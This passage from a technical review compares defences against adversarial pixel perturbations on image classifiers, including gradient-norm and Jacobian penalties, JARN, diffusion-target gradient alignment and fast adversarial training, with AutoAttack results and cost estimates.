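The size of the gradient is what JARN's adaptor hides from the discriminator and what Ross and Doshi-Velez penalise. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, worked out what such a penalty can achieve. For any perturbation $\delta$ no larger than $\epsilon$,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \le \ell(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_* + \omega(\epsilon)$$

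The norm marked with a star is the l1 norm for l-infinity attacks and the l2 norm for l2 attacks. The last term, $\omega(\epsilon)$, is the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation within $\epsilon$ of any image.

To relate the loss to the prediction, they define $\ell$ as the highest wrong score minus the true class's score, which is negative when the classifier is right. If the true class leads by 2 and the gradient has an l1 norm of 20, a perturbation of up to 8/255 per pixel can raise the linear part of the loss by at most 0.63. The prediction therefore holds unless the linear approximation is off by 1.37 or more. This gives a lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example, whereas the alignment argument behind JARN gives only an upper bound on an estimate of that distance.

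The bound depends on three quantities, and a gradient penalty directly controls only one of them. Dividing every score by 10 shrinks the gradient in the example to 2, but it also shrinks the lead to 0.2, so the classifier is no more robust. The third quantity, $\omega$, can be computed exactly only for the simplest networks. Finlay and Oberman estimate it from samples, so their bounds are heuristic and not guaranteed to hold.

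A small loss gradient can make a classifier seem robust on an image when it isn't. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images with ten steps of PGD. The attack failed on about 25 images that the network had classified correctly. The gradient's l1 norm averaged 0.03 on those images and 3,021 on the images where PGD succeeded. AutoAttack then succeeded on every image where PGD had failed.

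### Penalising the whole Jacobian

A penalty on the Jacobian removes one source of this problem, because the Jacobian need not shrink as the classifier grows confident. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalise its Frobenius norm, the square root of

$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_c \|J_c\|_2^2$$

For a correctly classified image, linearised robustness divides the lead over class $k$ by $\|J_y - J_k\|_2$. The square of that denominator is at most $2(\|J_y\|^2 + \|J_k\|^2)$, and so at most $2\|J\|_F^2$. The estimated distance is therefore at least

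$$\frac{\min_{k \ne y}\,(f_y - f_k)}{\sqrt{2}\,\|J\|_F}$$

They add the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training, much as Chan and colleagues added JARN's term only in the last quarter of training. On MNIST, adding the penalty late gave slightly better clean accuracy and robustness than using it from the start.

Jakubovitz and Giryes got good results on CIFAR-10, but their tests were easy. DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly linearises the classifier and steps towards the nearest boundary, needed perturbations averaging 1.21% of the image's norm to fool the ordinary network. The average rose to 1.43% with a penalty on the loss gradient and to 3.42% with the Jacobian penalty, which did not reduce clean accuracy. With adversarial training it was only 1.23%, so that baseline was barely a defence. The other two attacks were FGSM and JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels. They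 did not test against PGD or any attack that works without gradients.

Computing the exact penalty takes one backward pass per class. Hoffman and colleagues avoid this with random projections. If $v$ is a random vector of length 1 with one entry per class, and $C$ is the number of classes, then

$$\|J\|_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}_v\,\|v^\top J\|_2^2$$

and $v^\top J$ is the input gradient of the single number $v \cdot f(x)$, which one backward pass provides. Take two classes with rows $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so that the true value is 10. The vector $(1, 0)$ gives an estimate of 18 and $(0, 1)$ gives 2, which average to 10. A single estimate is very noisy, but the noise largely cancels over a batch. By their variance formula, the error for ten classes and 100 similar images is at most about 12%. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small MNIST network and about twice as long for a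 ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

The penalty shrinks the Jacobian as intended. In a small CIFAR-10 network, it cut the average norm from 115 to 4, while clean accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. The evidence for robustness is weaker. Hoffman and colleagues tested with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but their adversarial training used FGSM examples with an epsilon of at most 0.01, so outperforming it is weak evidence. On ResNet-18, the Carlini–Wagner attack failed on some images at any distance, which they attributed to attack settings they had not tuned. An attack with no distance limit should eventually fool the network on every image, so these results probably overstate the ResNet-18's robustness. They also reused the penalty's weight from MNIST unchanged, which may have limited the method's performance on CIFAR-10.

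### Replacing double backpropagation with a finite difference

Finlay and Oberman estimate the size of the gradient by taking a small step and measuring how much the loss rises:

$$\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_* \approx \frac{\ell(x + h d) - \ell(x)}{h}$$

Here $h$ is the length of the step and $d$ is the direction of steepest ascent, which for l-infinity attacks is the sign of the gradient. One backward pass to the pixels gives $d$, which training then treats as a constant. A second forward pass gives the loss at $x + hd$, and an ordinary backward pass updates the weights to lower the square of the estimate. This method avoids computing a mixed derivative. Finlay and Oberman measured it to be about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks of the size used for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

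The approximation error is useful because it makes training also discourage the loss from bending upwards within the step, which is part of what $\omega$ measures. For example, if the slope is 2 and $h$ is 0.1, a linear loss would rise by 0.2. If the loss instead rises by 0.5, the estimated slope is 5 and the squared penalty is 25 instead of 4. The difference also includes any ReLU kinks crossed between the two points, which automatic differentiation of the gradient leaves out. However, $x + hd$ is an FGSM example with an epsilon of $h$, so the method may be at risk of the collapse that FGSM training can suffer.

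Finlay and Oberman trained ImageNet networks this way in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards and claim robustness competitive with adversarial training. The work predates AutoAttack, so the claim needs to be retested with it.

### A norm penalty under AutoAttack

Finlay and Oberman turned to finite differences partly because they judged that double backpropagation does not scale to ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used it there anyway, with the objective

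$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\epsilon$ is 4/255 and $\sigma = 0.225$ is the standard deviation by which the pixels are scaled. The ratio $\epsilon/\sigma$ is the attack limit in the network's own units, so the penalty is 1.2 times the largest rise in the loss that the linear approximation allows. The network was a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer with smooth activation functions, and training started from an ordinary pretrained one. The table compares it with adversarial training using three PGD steps.

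| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient norm | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, three steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The network trained with the penalty saw only clean images, yet it reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy in 63% of the time. A heavier penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

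This result also passes the checks that JARN's failed. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. PGD examples made on the adversarially trained network left this network with 63.59% accuracy, compared with 54% under a direct attack with 100 steps, so an attacker does better using this network's own gradients. Accuracy falls smoothly to zero as epsilon grows.

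The remaining gap of 4.5 points seems to come from how the networks behave between the clean image and the edge of the permitted range. On clean images, the two robust networks have the same average gradient length, 0.31, and nearly the same curvature of the loss relative to its slope, 2.15 and 2.17. Along the path to an adversarial example, however, the curvature, slope and loss all rise faster in the network with the norm penalty. The penalty controls the gradient only at the training images, so the architecture determines $\omega$.

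Curvature regularisation goes after this term directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), penalise the change in the gradient over a short step,

$$\|\nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2$$

where $z$ points along the sign of the gradient. The classifier may keep a steep loss as long as the slope stays the same over the step, which makes the loss nearly linear in the direction where an attack is likely to go. RobustBench lists its accuracy under AutoAttack as 38.50% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

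### Smooth activations and JARN's failed baseline

Earlier work had found norm penalties much weaker than adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the difference to the activation function. They took a pretrained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLU units with GELU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape, and fine-tuned each version for three epochs to recover from the change. Then they trained copies with each defence. The table shows ImageNet accuracy, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

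| Activation | Norm penalty, clean | Norm penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Smooth units improve adversarial training by one or two points and the norm penalty by about 23. The proposed explanation is that a ReLU network's gradient jumps at its kinks, which also made Rowan's small networks fail. The missing contribution at the kinks can therefore be large enough to ruin training with a ReLU classifier, at least under a strong penalty.

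Even with smooth units, training collapsed without an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, or when the learning rate started too high, because the size of the gradient changes drastically in the first epochs. The Swin Transformer trained successfully with a starting learning rate of 0.00001 and a penalty weight that rose to its full value over five epochs.

All this casts doubt on one of the baselines in the JARN paper, a CIFAR-10 network trained with double backpropagation. It had 0% accuracy under PGD20, compared with JARN's 15.5%. The ordinary network also scored 0%, so the weight on the gradient penalty may have been too small to have an effect, and the comparison may overstate how much the discriminator adds over a plain penalty on gradient size. Choosing too small a weight is an easy mistake, because squared gradients are tiny, as they were in IGAM. A larger weight might also have failed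 if the Wide-ResNet used ReLU units.

The baseline's clean accuracy helps distinguish these cases. An effective penalty lowers it by several points, and one that breaks training lowers it far more, so if the baseline matches an ordinary network's clean accuracy, its penalty was probably too weak. On CIFAR-10, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' norm penalty lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 89.38% to 77.74% and gave it 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Their adversarially trained network reached 42.05% under the same attack, but its clean accuracy was only 69.81%, and they label its training epsilon as 4, half the test limit, so the 2.45-point gap is not reliable. The 39.60% still shows that a result of 0% understates what a norm penalty can do.

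### Setting the gradient's direction

Ganz and colleagues leave the size of the gradient free and train its direction. For each image and each class $t$, they choose a target direction $g(x,t)$ and minimise

$$L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda \sum_t \left(1 - \frac{\nabla f_t(x) \cdot g(x,t)}{\|\nabla f_t(x)\|\,\|g(x,t)\|}\right)$$

If a class score has the gradient $(3, 4)$ and the target is $(4, 3)$, the cosine is 0.96 and the term is 0.04. A gradient of $(30, 40)$ gives the same result.

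The simplest target is $r_t - x$, which points from the image $x$ towards a representative $r_t$ of the class. The representative can be an arbitrary image of the class, the average of all its images, or the one nearest to $x$. With class averages, a classifier that scores each class by $-\tfrac12\|x - r_t\|^2$ would match the targets exactly, since the gradient of that score is $r_t - x$. This classifier picks the nearest average, and the difference between any two of its scores is linear in $x$. Training on these targets therefore favours smooth decision boundaries, even though nothing penalises the size of the gradient. But a nearest-average classifier is poor at recognising photographs, which may be why these targets work best with a small weight, 0.2 on CIFAR-10.

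A better target comes from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Such a model estimates the direction in which a noisy image $x_\tau$ becomes more probable, either among all images or among those of one class. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two is the direction in which the class becomes more probable:

$$\nabla \log p(t \mid x_\tau) = \nabla \log p(x_\tau \mid t) - \nabla \log p(x_\tau)$$

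Ganz and colleagues use this as the target for the clean image, which assumes that moderate noise hardly changes the class probabilities. If there is too little noise, the two directions nearly cancel, and if there is too much, the result is barely related to the image.

They compute all the targets before training. CIFAR-10 needs ten targets for each of 50,000 images, which is about 1.5 billion numbers, or 6 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. Anyone who randomly crops or flips a training image has to crop or flip its targets the same way.

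All the results below are under AutoAttack. The l2 limit is 0.5, and the l-infinity limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on STL, a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| | Diffusion targets | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| | Adversarial, l-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
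| | Adversarial, l2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | Class averages | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
| | Diffusion targets | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.1% |
| | Adversarial, l-infinity | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |
| | Adversarial, l2 | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |
| STL, ResNet-18 | Class averages | 70.66% | 58.90% | 33.71% |
| | Diffusion targets | 74.79% | 65.96% | 43.53% |
| | Adversarial, l-infinity | 54.90% | 46.33% | 28.30% |
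| | Adversarial, l2 | 54.99% | 46.04% | 23.33% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, diffusion targets come within about a point of l-infinity adversarial training under l2 attack but fall almost 14 points short under l-infinity attack. The baseline is not especially strong, since Lee and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 kept 41.12% accuracy. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the cosine suits l2 attacks better because it is a Euclidean measure. When they doubled the l2 limit to 1.0, the network with diffusion targets kept 30.43% accuracy, more than either adversarially trained network. At an l-infinity limit of 16/255, it kept only 1.92%, compared with 8.02% for l-infinity adversarial training.

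On STL, alignment beats adversarial training by 15 points under l-infinity attack and nearly 20 under l2. On the vision transformer, it has higher accuracy on clean images and under l2 attack but is 2.5 points behind under l-infinity. Adversarial training is known to struggle in both settings, because it needs more data than ordinary training and works poorly on transformers trained from scratch, so alignment's advantage may not carry over to larger datasets or pretrained networks. Alignment also does less well with 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under l-infinity attack was 8.24% with the diffusion targets and 14.63% with l-infinity adversarial training.

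### Aligning gradients with edges

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried a target that needs no other network. They filter the image to measure how fast brightness changes horizontally and vertically, then square the two results and add them to get a map that is bright along edges. The loss is the cosine term above, computed for one class per image. They sample that class from a sharpened version of the network's predictions.

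On ImageNet, the edge-aligned Swin Transformer had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 62% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved. This is the best evidence so far that image-like gradients can bring some robustness on a large dataset. But training for gradient direction may also have shrunk the gradients, so the result does not prove that direction alone caused the robustness. The paper reports gradient lengths for the norm-penalised and adversarially trained networks but not for the edge-aligned one.

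Two variants of the method failed. The first aligned the magnitudes of the class-score gradient with the edges and ignored the signs. Training converged and the gradient images looked right, but the signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network was not robust. The second used the loss gradient instead, which JARN also trains, and the cosine similarity was still zero after 27 epochs.

The edge target is the same for every class, so a network could match it by adding the same function of the input to every class score. This would not change any prediction, and the function would cancel out of the loss gradient. That would explain why only the class-score version could be trained. It also fits the measured correlations between gradient magnitude and edges. In the adversarially trained network, the correlation is about 0.57 for the loss gradient and 0.56 for the class-score gradient.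 In the edge-aligned network, it is 0.39 for the loss gradient and 0.61 for the class-score gradient. Some of the alignment therefore probably has no effect on predictions, although the edge-aligned network's 35% accuracy under AutoAttack shows that some of it does.

### Whether the discriminator is needed

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.26% for JARN, 23.97% for the diffusion targets, 38.50% for curvature regularisation and 39.60% for the norm penalty. The networks and training recipes differ too much to rank the last three, but those differences cannot explain why JARN scored so far below them. None of these methods trains the classifier to label adversarial examples correctly, so the lack of such training cannot explain the gap either. Leaving gradients out of the objective is not enough to make a network robust, since Zou and colleagues' reward-trained network did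 so and was hardly more robust than an ordinary one.

The more likely causes are three limitations of JARN's discriminator. It cannot detect the size of the gradient, never compares a gradient with its own image, and uses whole photographs as the reference. A norm penalty fixes the first and the diffusion targets fix the other two, both with a loss that stays the same throughout training. The diffusion model also replaces the discriminator as the source of information about what natural images look like, but it is trained beforehand and provides a separate target for each image and class.

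The evidence for a discriminator is stronger in IGAM, where the discriminator raised accuracy under PGD20 more than the squared difference did. But Chan and colleagues did not try a cosine loss or a well-tuned norm penalty in its place.

Neither Ganz and colleagues nor Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network with a discriminator, and Chan and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, so none of them offers a matched comparison. It would not be hard to set one up by training the same architecture, with smooth activations and the same input noise, using a norm penalty alone, a discriminator alone, and both, each at its best weight. A test of IGAM would also need a fourth network trained to match the teacher's gradients through a cosine loss. If the discriminator does not improve robustness under AutoAttack beyond what the norm penalty or the cosine loss achieves, it is not worth the trouble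 of training.

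## Cost, clean accuracy and combination with adversarial training

Chan and colleagues developed JARN partly because adversarial training is slow. On CIFAR-10, JARN took 217 seconds per epoch, compared with 704 for seven-step adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 93.9% instead of 87.3%. These advantages matter little if AutoAttack reduces JARN's accuracy to 0.26%. JARN also competes with one-step adversarial training, which needs about the same computation per update and has had a simple fix since 2020 that makes it work.

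### Passes per update

An ordinary weight update takes one round, meaning one forward and one backward pass. Every PGD step adds a round, so seven-step adversarial training takes eight rounds per update and one-step training takes two. JARN makes one forward pass through the classifier and one backward pass to the pixels. Its final backward pass then goes through the classifier twice, for a total of about two rounds, plus a little computation for the adaptor and discriminator. IGAM needs another round to compute the teacher's gradient if the teacher is as large as the student.

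*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports timings that fit this count. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, an epoch took 104.94 seconds with seven PGD steps and 25.36 seconds with one step. The paper also gives timings for "free" adversarial training, which repeats each batch eight times and uses a single backward pass for both the weight update and the next perturbation. If each repeat is counted separately, an epoch of free training requires the same computation as an ordinary epoch, and it took 13.08 seconds. Epochs with seven PGD steps and one step took 8.0 and 1.9 times as long as this, respectively.

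Double backpropagation also needs more memory. Ordinary training and each PGD step store every layer's activations only until the backward pass has used them, so seven PGD steps need hardly more peak memory than one. JARN and IGAM must also keep the signals from the backward pass to the pixels, which are the same size as the activations. For a batch of 128 images, a layer with 160 channels of 32×32 values needs 84 megabytes for the activations and another 84 for the signals, in 32-bit precision. The classifier may therefore need about twice as much memory for these values as in adversarial training, which can force a smaller batch. Chan and colleagues report no memory measurements for either method.

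### Measured times

The table compares the count with Chan and colleagues' average times per CIFAR-10 epoch. The count for JARN-AT1, the variant with one-step adversarial training, assumes one attack step followed by a JARN update.

| Training | Rounds per update | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| JARN | about 2 | 217 |
| One-step adversarial training | 2 | 267 |
| JARN-AT1 | about 3 | 294 |
| Seven-step adversarial training | 8 | 704 |

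JARN is faster here than one-step training, although the count is about the same, probably because its discriminator term was active only in the last quarter of training. Going from one attack step to seven added 437 seconds per epoch, or about 73 per step, which implies about 194 seconds for an ordinary epoch. By this estimate, JARN's term added 23 seconds to ordinary training and 27 to one-step training, much less than a single attack step. If these are averages over the whole run, the term added 91 to 108 seconds in the epochs that used it, which is plausible for double backpropagation. Using JARN throughout would then take roughly 285 to 300 seconds per epoch, slightly more than one-step adversarial training.

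Chan and colleagues report that IGAM takes 347 seconds per epoch, compared with 815 for seven-step adversarial training, but the IGAM figure excludes the teacher's adversarial training. Over 200 epochs, IGAM saves 26 hours per student. Adversarially training a teacher for 200 epochs at 815 seconds each takes 45 hours, so training a new teacher saves time overall only if it is used for at least two students. A Tiny-ImageNet teacher, which takes about eight times as long per epoch, would have to be used for about 14 students to make up its training time.

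Seconds per epoch can also mislead, because methods need different numbers of epochs. Wong and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method and looked for the shortest training that reached 45% accuracy under PGD. Free training needed 80 short epochs and seven-step training needed 10 long ones, and both took about 17.5 minutes. One-step training needed 15 epochs and took 6.3 minutes. All three used half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises once and then falls. On the same hardware, the original seven-step recipe of Mądry and colleagues, with its larger network and 205 epochs, took 83 hours. The better recipe and smaller network therefore saved far more time than JARN's threefold reduction per epoch.

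Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, divide earlier methods for reducing the compute of adversarial training into three groups, which reuse computation between updates, take fewer attack steps, or replace the attack with a penalty on the shape of the loss. JARN is closest to the third group. Johnson and Rim's own regulariser finds sensitive directions from the network's weights and active ReLU units, without differentiating with respect to the image. It takes the same compute as 2.8 PGD steps. They tested it only on MNIST, where it matched three-step training for small l2 perturbations but not for larger ones.

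### Clean accuracy without robust accuracy

JARN's clean accuracy is 93.9%, only 1.1 points below the ordinary network's 95.0%. JARN-AT1's is 84.8%, lower than even that of seven-step adversarial training. JARN avoids most of the usual loss of clean accuracy, but it also lacks the robustness that normally comes with that loss.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many inputs come from an attacker. If a share $q$ of the inputs are attacked, overall accuracy is

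$$(1-q)\,C + q\,R$$

where $C$ is clean accuracy and $R$ is robust accuracy. On RobustBench, $C$ and $R$ are 94.78% and 0% for an ordinary network, 93.79% and 0.26% for JARN, and 87.14% and 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. The ordinary network has the highest overall accuracy when $q$ is below about 15%, and the adversarially trained network has the highest above that. JARN is never the best of the three. It beats the ordinary network only when more than 79% of inputs are attacked, and by then adversarial training is more than 30 points ahead of both.

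### Why one-step adversarial training collapses

Chan and colleagues' one-step network failed because of catastrophic overfitting, a term coined by Wong and colleagues. This failure often happens within a single epoch. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 run in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then the two attacks had been almost equally effective, with PGD's average loss never more than 5% above FGSM's.

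FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the input gradient is constant throughout the permitted range. Training can therefore lower the loss on FGSM examples by bending the classifier's loss surface. Suppose the loss is 1.0 at the image, rises to 3.0 halfway to the edge of the range and falls to 0.2 at the edge. FGSM follows the slope at the image and steps straight to the edge, where the loss is 0.2. Training on this example corrects almost nothing, while PGD takes shorter steps and can stop near the peak. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending by the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy, which dropped sharply when the network collapsed. They call this similarity "gradient alignment", but it compares gradients at nearby points, not a gradient with an image.

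Wong and colleagues' fix was to begin the step at a random point in the permitted range:

$$\delta = \Pi\big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))\big), \qquad \eta_i \sim U(-\epsilon, \epsilon)$$

Here $\Pi$ limits every entry of the perturbation to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

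| Start | Step size | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step training | | 82.46% | 50.69% |

RobustBench lists 43.21% under AutoAttack for their network, so most of this robustness is real. They also computed the exact robust accuracy of small MNIST networks at an epsilon of 0.1. It was 96.8% with one-step training and 96.7% with PGD training.

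Wong and colleagues thought that random starts help because the training examples then cover the whole permitted range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion give a better-supported explanation, that the perturbations become shorter on average. They prove that the average l2 length is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. With $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$, this is 0.89 times the length of an ordinary FGSM perturbation, as if the step were about 7/255 instead of 8/255. With $\alpha = 2\epsilon$, the reduction disappears, and this is the setting that collapsed in the table. Shortening the step to 7/255 without any randomness gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for random starts and 36.35% for plain FGSM, all with early stopping.

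Random starts therefore don't remove the underlying problem. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, random starts raised the largest workable epsilon from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy was 0% at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that random starts delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), successful training depends on recovering from collapses. In its experiments, plain FGSM training without random starts reached reasonable robustness when a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse.

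A simple safeguard is to run PGD regularly on a small batch of training images and stop training when accuracy on the attacked images suddenly drops. Other methods change the training itself. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes two of them. N-FGSM uses stronger noise and omits the projection. GradAlign, a regulariser by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, encourages similar gradients at nearby points. Like JARN, GradAlign trains a function of the input gradient, but it still trains on adversarial examples. RobustBench lists its accuracy under AutoAttack as 43.93%.

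### What JARN adds to one-step training

JARN-AT1 was slightly more accurate than seven-step adversarial training under the PGD20 attack and took less than half the time to train. Chan and colleagues concluded that JARN adds to the robustness that adversarial training provides.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD5 | PGD10 | PGD20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 91.7% | 94.5% | 0.25% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
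| JARN-AT1 | 84.8% | 65.7% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% |
| Seven-step | 87.3% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |

JARN-AT1's lead over seven-step adversarial training shrinks from 9.5 points under FGSM to 0.8 under PGD20, a gap that sampling error alone could produce on 10,000 test images. JARN-AT1 also lost 10% of its remaining accuracy when the attack went from 10 to 20 steps, compared with 3% for seven-step training, so it might well have fallen behind in a longer attack. No published AutoAttack result settles which method is more robust.

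The improvement over one-step training, from 0.01% to 46.7%, is too large to be sampling error, but it may have little to do with the discriminator. JARN adds uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to every training image, the same distribution that Wong and colleagues use for their random starts. Chan and colleagues do not say how they combined this noise with the attack. If JARN-AT1 computes its FGSM examples from the noisy images, it already contains Wong and colleagues' fix for one-step training, which alone gave 46.06% under a stronger version of PGD. If it also omits the projection, it resembles N-FGSM.

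The discriminator may have helped. Mądry and colleagues' recipe, on which Chan and colleagues based theirs, runs for about 200 epochs, long enough for one-step training to collapse even with random starts. Rewarding image-like gradients on noisy copies might also keep the gradients at nearby points similar, as GradAlign does. The missing control is a network trained with the same noise and FGSM examples but no discriminator. If it also reached about 46%, the discriminator would have had no measurable benefit.

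### Gradient alignment added to adversarial training

Ganz and colleagues combined adversarial training with their cosine loss instead of a discriminator, and tested the combination under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, they added the loss to TRADES with a Wide-ResNet and to l2 adversarial training with a ResNet-18.

| Training | Clean | l2, 0.5 | l-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 83.04% | 57.41% | 43.54% |
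| TRADES with alignment | 84.59% | 62.66% | 45.78% |
| Adversarial, l2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, l2, with alignment | 85.54% | 61.73% | 23.52% |

All four robustness figures improved, and clean accuracy rose with TRADES. In both cases the larger gain was against the norm not used in training. But each result comes from a single training run, and the TRADES baseline is weak. RobustBench lists 53.08% robust accuracy for a TRADES network with the same architecture and almost the same epsilon, 7 points above Ganz and colleagues' improved version. Alignment may have partly compensated for weaknesses in their baseline, in which case the gain would be smaller with a better one.

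The effect on training time is also hard to judge. Ganz and colleagues found that training with their loss was 2.13 times faster than seven-step adversarial training, but they timed batches of a single image, which use a graphics card inefficiently. If that ratio held for larger batches, adding the loss to seven-step training would increase training time by up to 47%. Training the diffusion model that supplies the targets takes several more hours, though one model can supply targets for many classifiers.

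### Robustness at epsilons not used in training

An adversarially trained network is usually most robust near the epsilon it trained with, so a method that does not depend on a training epsilon might be more robust at other epsilons. Chan and colleagues compared JARN-AT1 with two networks that had seven-step adversarial training, one at 8/255 and one at 12/255, and report that JARN-AT1 was more robust at higher epsilons. (The paper gives the range of these epsilons as "at most 8/255", probably a misprint for "at least".) The comparison provides little evidence about JARN itself, because JARN-AT1 trains on FGSM examples and so has a training epsilon. The attacks also used at most 20 PGD steps, and JARN-AT1's lead at 8/255 was already disappearing with that many steps.

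Ganz and colleagues' AutoAttack results at doubled epsilons are more reliable, but show a lead over adversarial training only under l2 attack. They also compared a network trained with diffusion targets to one trained with l2 adversarial training on seven other attacks. The network trained with diffusion targets did better on five, including blurring (51.54% against 28.03%) and reduced contrast (44.71% against 20.02%), and slightly worse on two. This is decent evidence that alignment helps against some changes that neither network trained on. This evidence doesn't extend to JARN, which doesn't use diffusion targets.

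### Current results and a choice of method

In April 2026, the top-ranked CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.68% clean accuracy. Adversarial training can therefore now match JARN's clean accuracy almost exactly, but doing so took a 94-layer Wide-ResNet and 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many images as in CIFAR-10's training set. Smaller networks trained on less data still give useful results. One ResNet-18 reached 58.50% accuracy under AutoAttack with 100 million synthetic images, and another reached 52.48% with none.

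The table suggests where to start for a given goal and budget. Accuracy is under AutoAttack, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

| Goal or situation | Training budget | Method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, attacks unlikely | Ordinary | Ordinary training | 0% |
| Basic robustness at low cost | About twice ordinary | One-step training with random starts and PGD checks | 43.21% |
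| More robustness, small network, no extra images | Several times ordinary | Multi-step adversarial training with strong augmentation | 52.48% |
| Highest robustness | Very large | Adversarial training with a huge network and synthetic images | 73.71% |
| Robust teacher available for the same task | No attack during student training | Matching the teacher's activations | 53.93% |
| Pretrained ImageNet transformer | About 2.5 times ordinary | Gradient-norm penalty | 51.58% at 4/255 |
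| Only a few thousand training images | Less than seven-step training, plus a diffusion model | Cosine loss with diffusion targets | 43.53% on STL at 4/255 |

JARN is not included because one-step adversarial training gives far more robustness for about the same computation. IGAM could be an option when a robust teacher exists only for another task, but its students first need to be tested with AutoAttack.

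A fair comparison between a discriminator-based method and adversarial training should give both the same architecture, data, numerical precision and number of hyperparameter settings to try. It should compare robust accuracy after equal total time on the same hardware, because equal numbers of epochs favour the method with slower epochs. Total time includes the hyperparameter search and the training of any teacher or diffusion model. Each method also needs several training runs, since one-step adversarial training may collapse in one run and not in another. The adversarial baselines should include one-step training with random starts and a well-tuned multi-step recipe.
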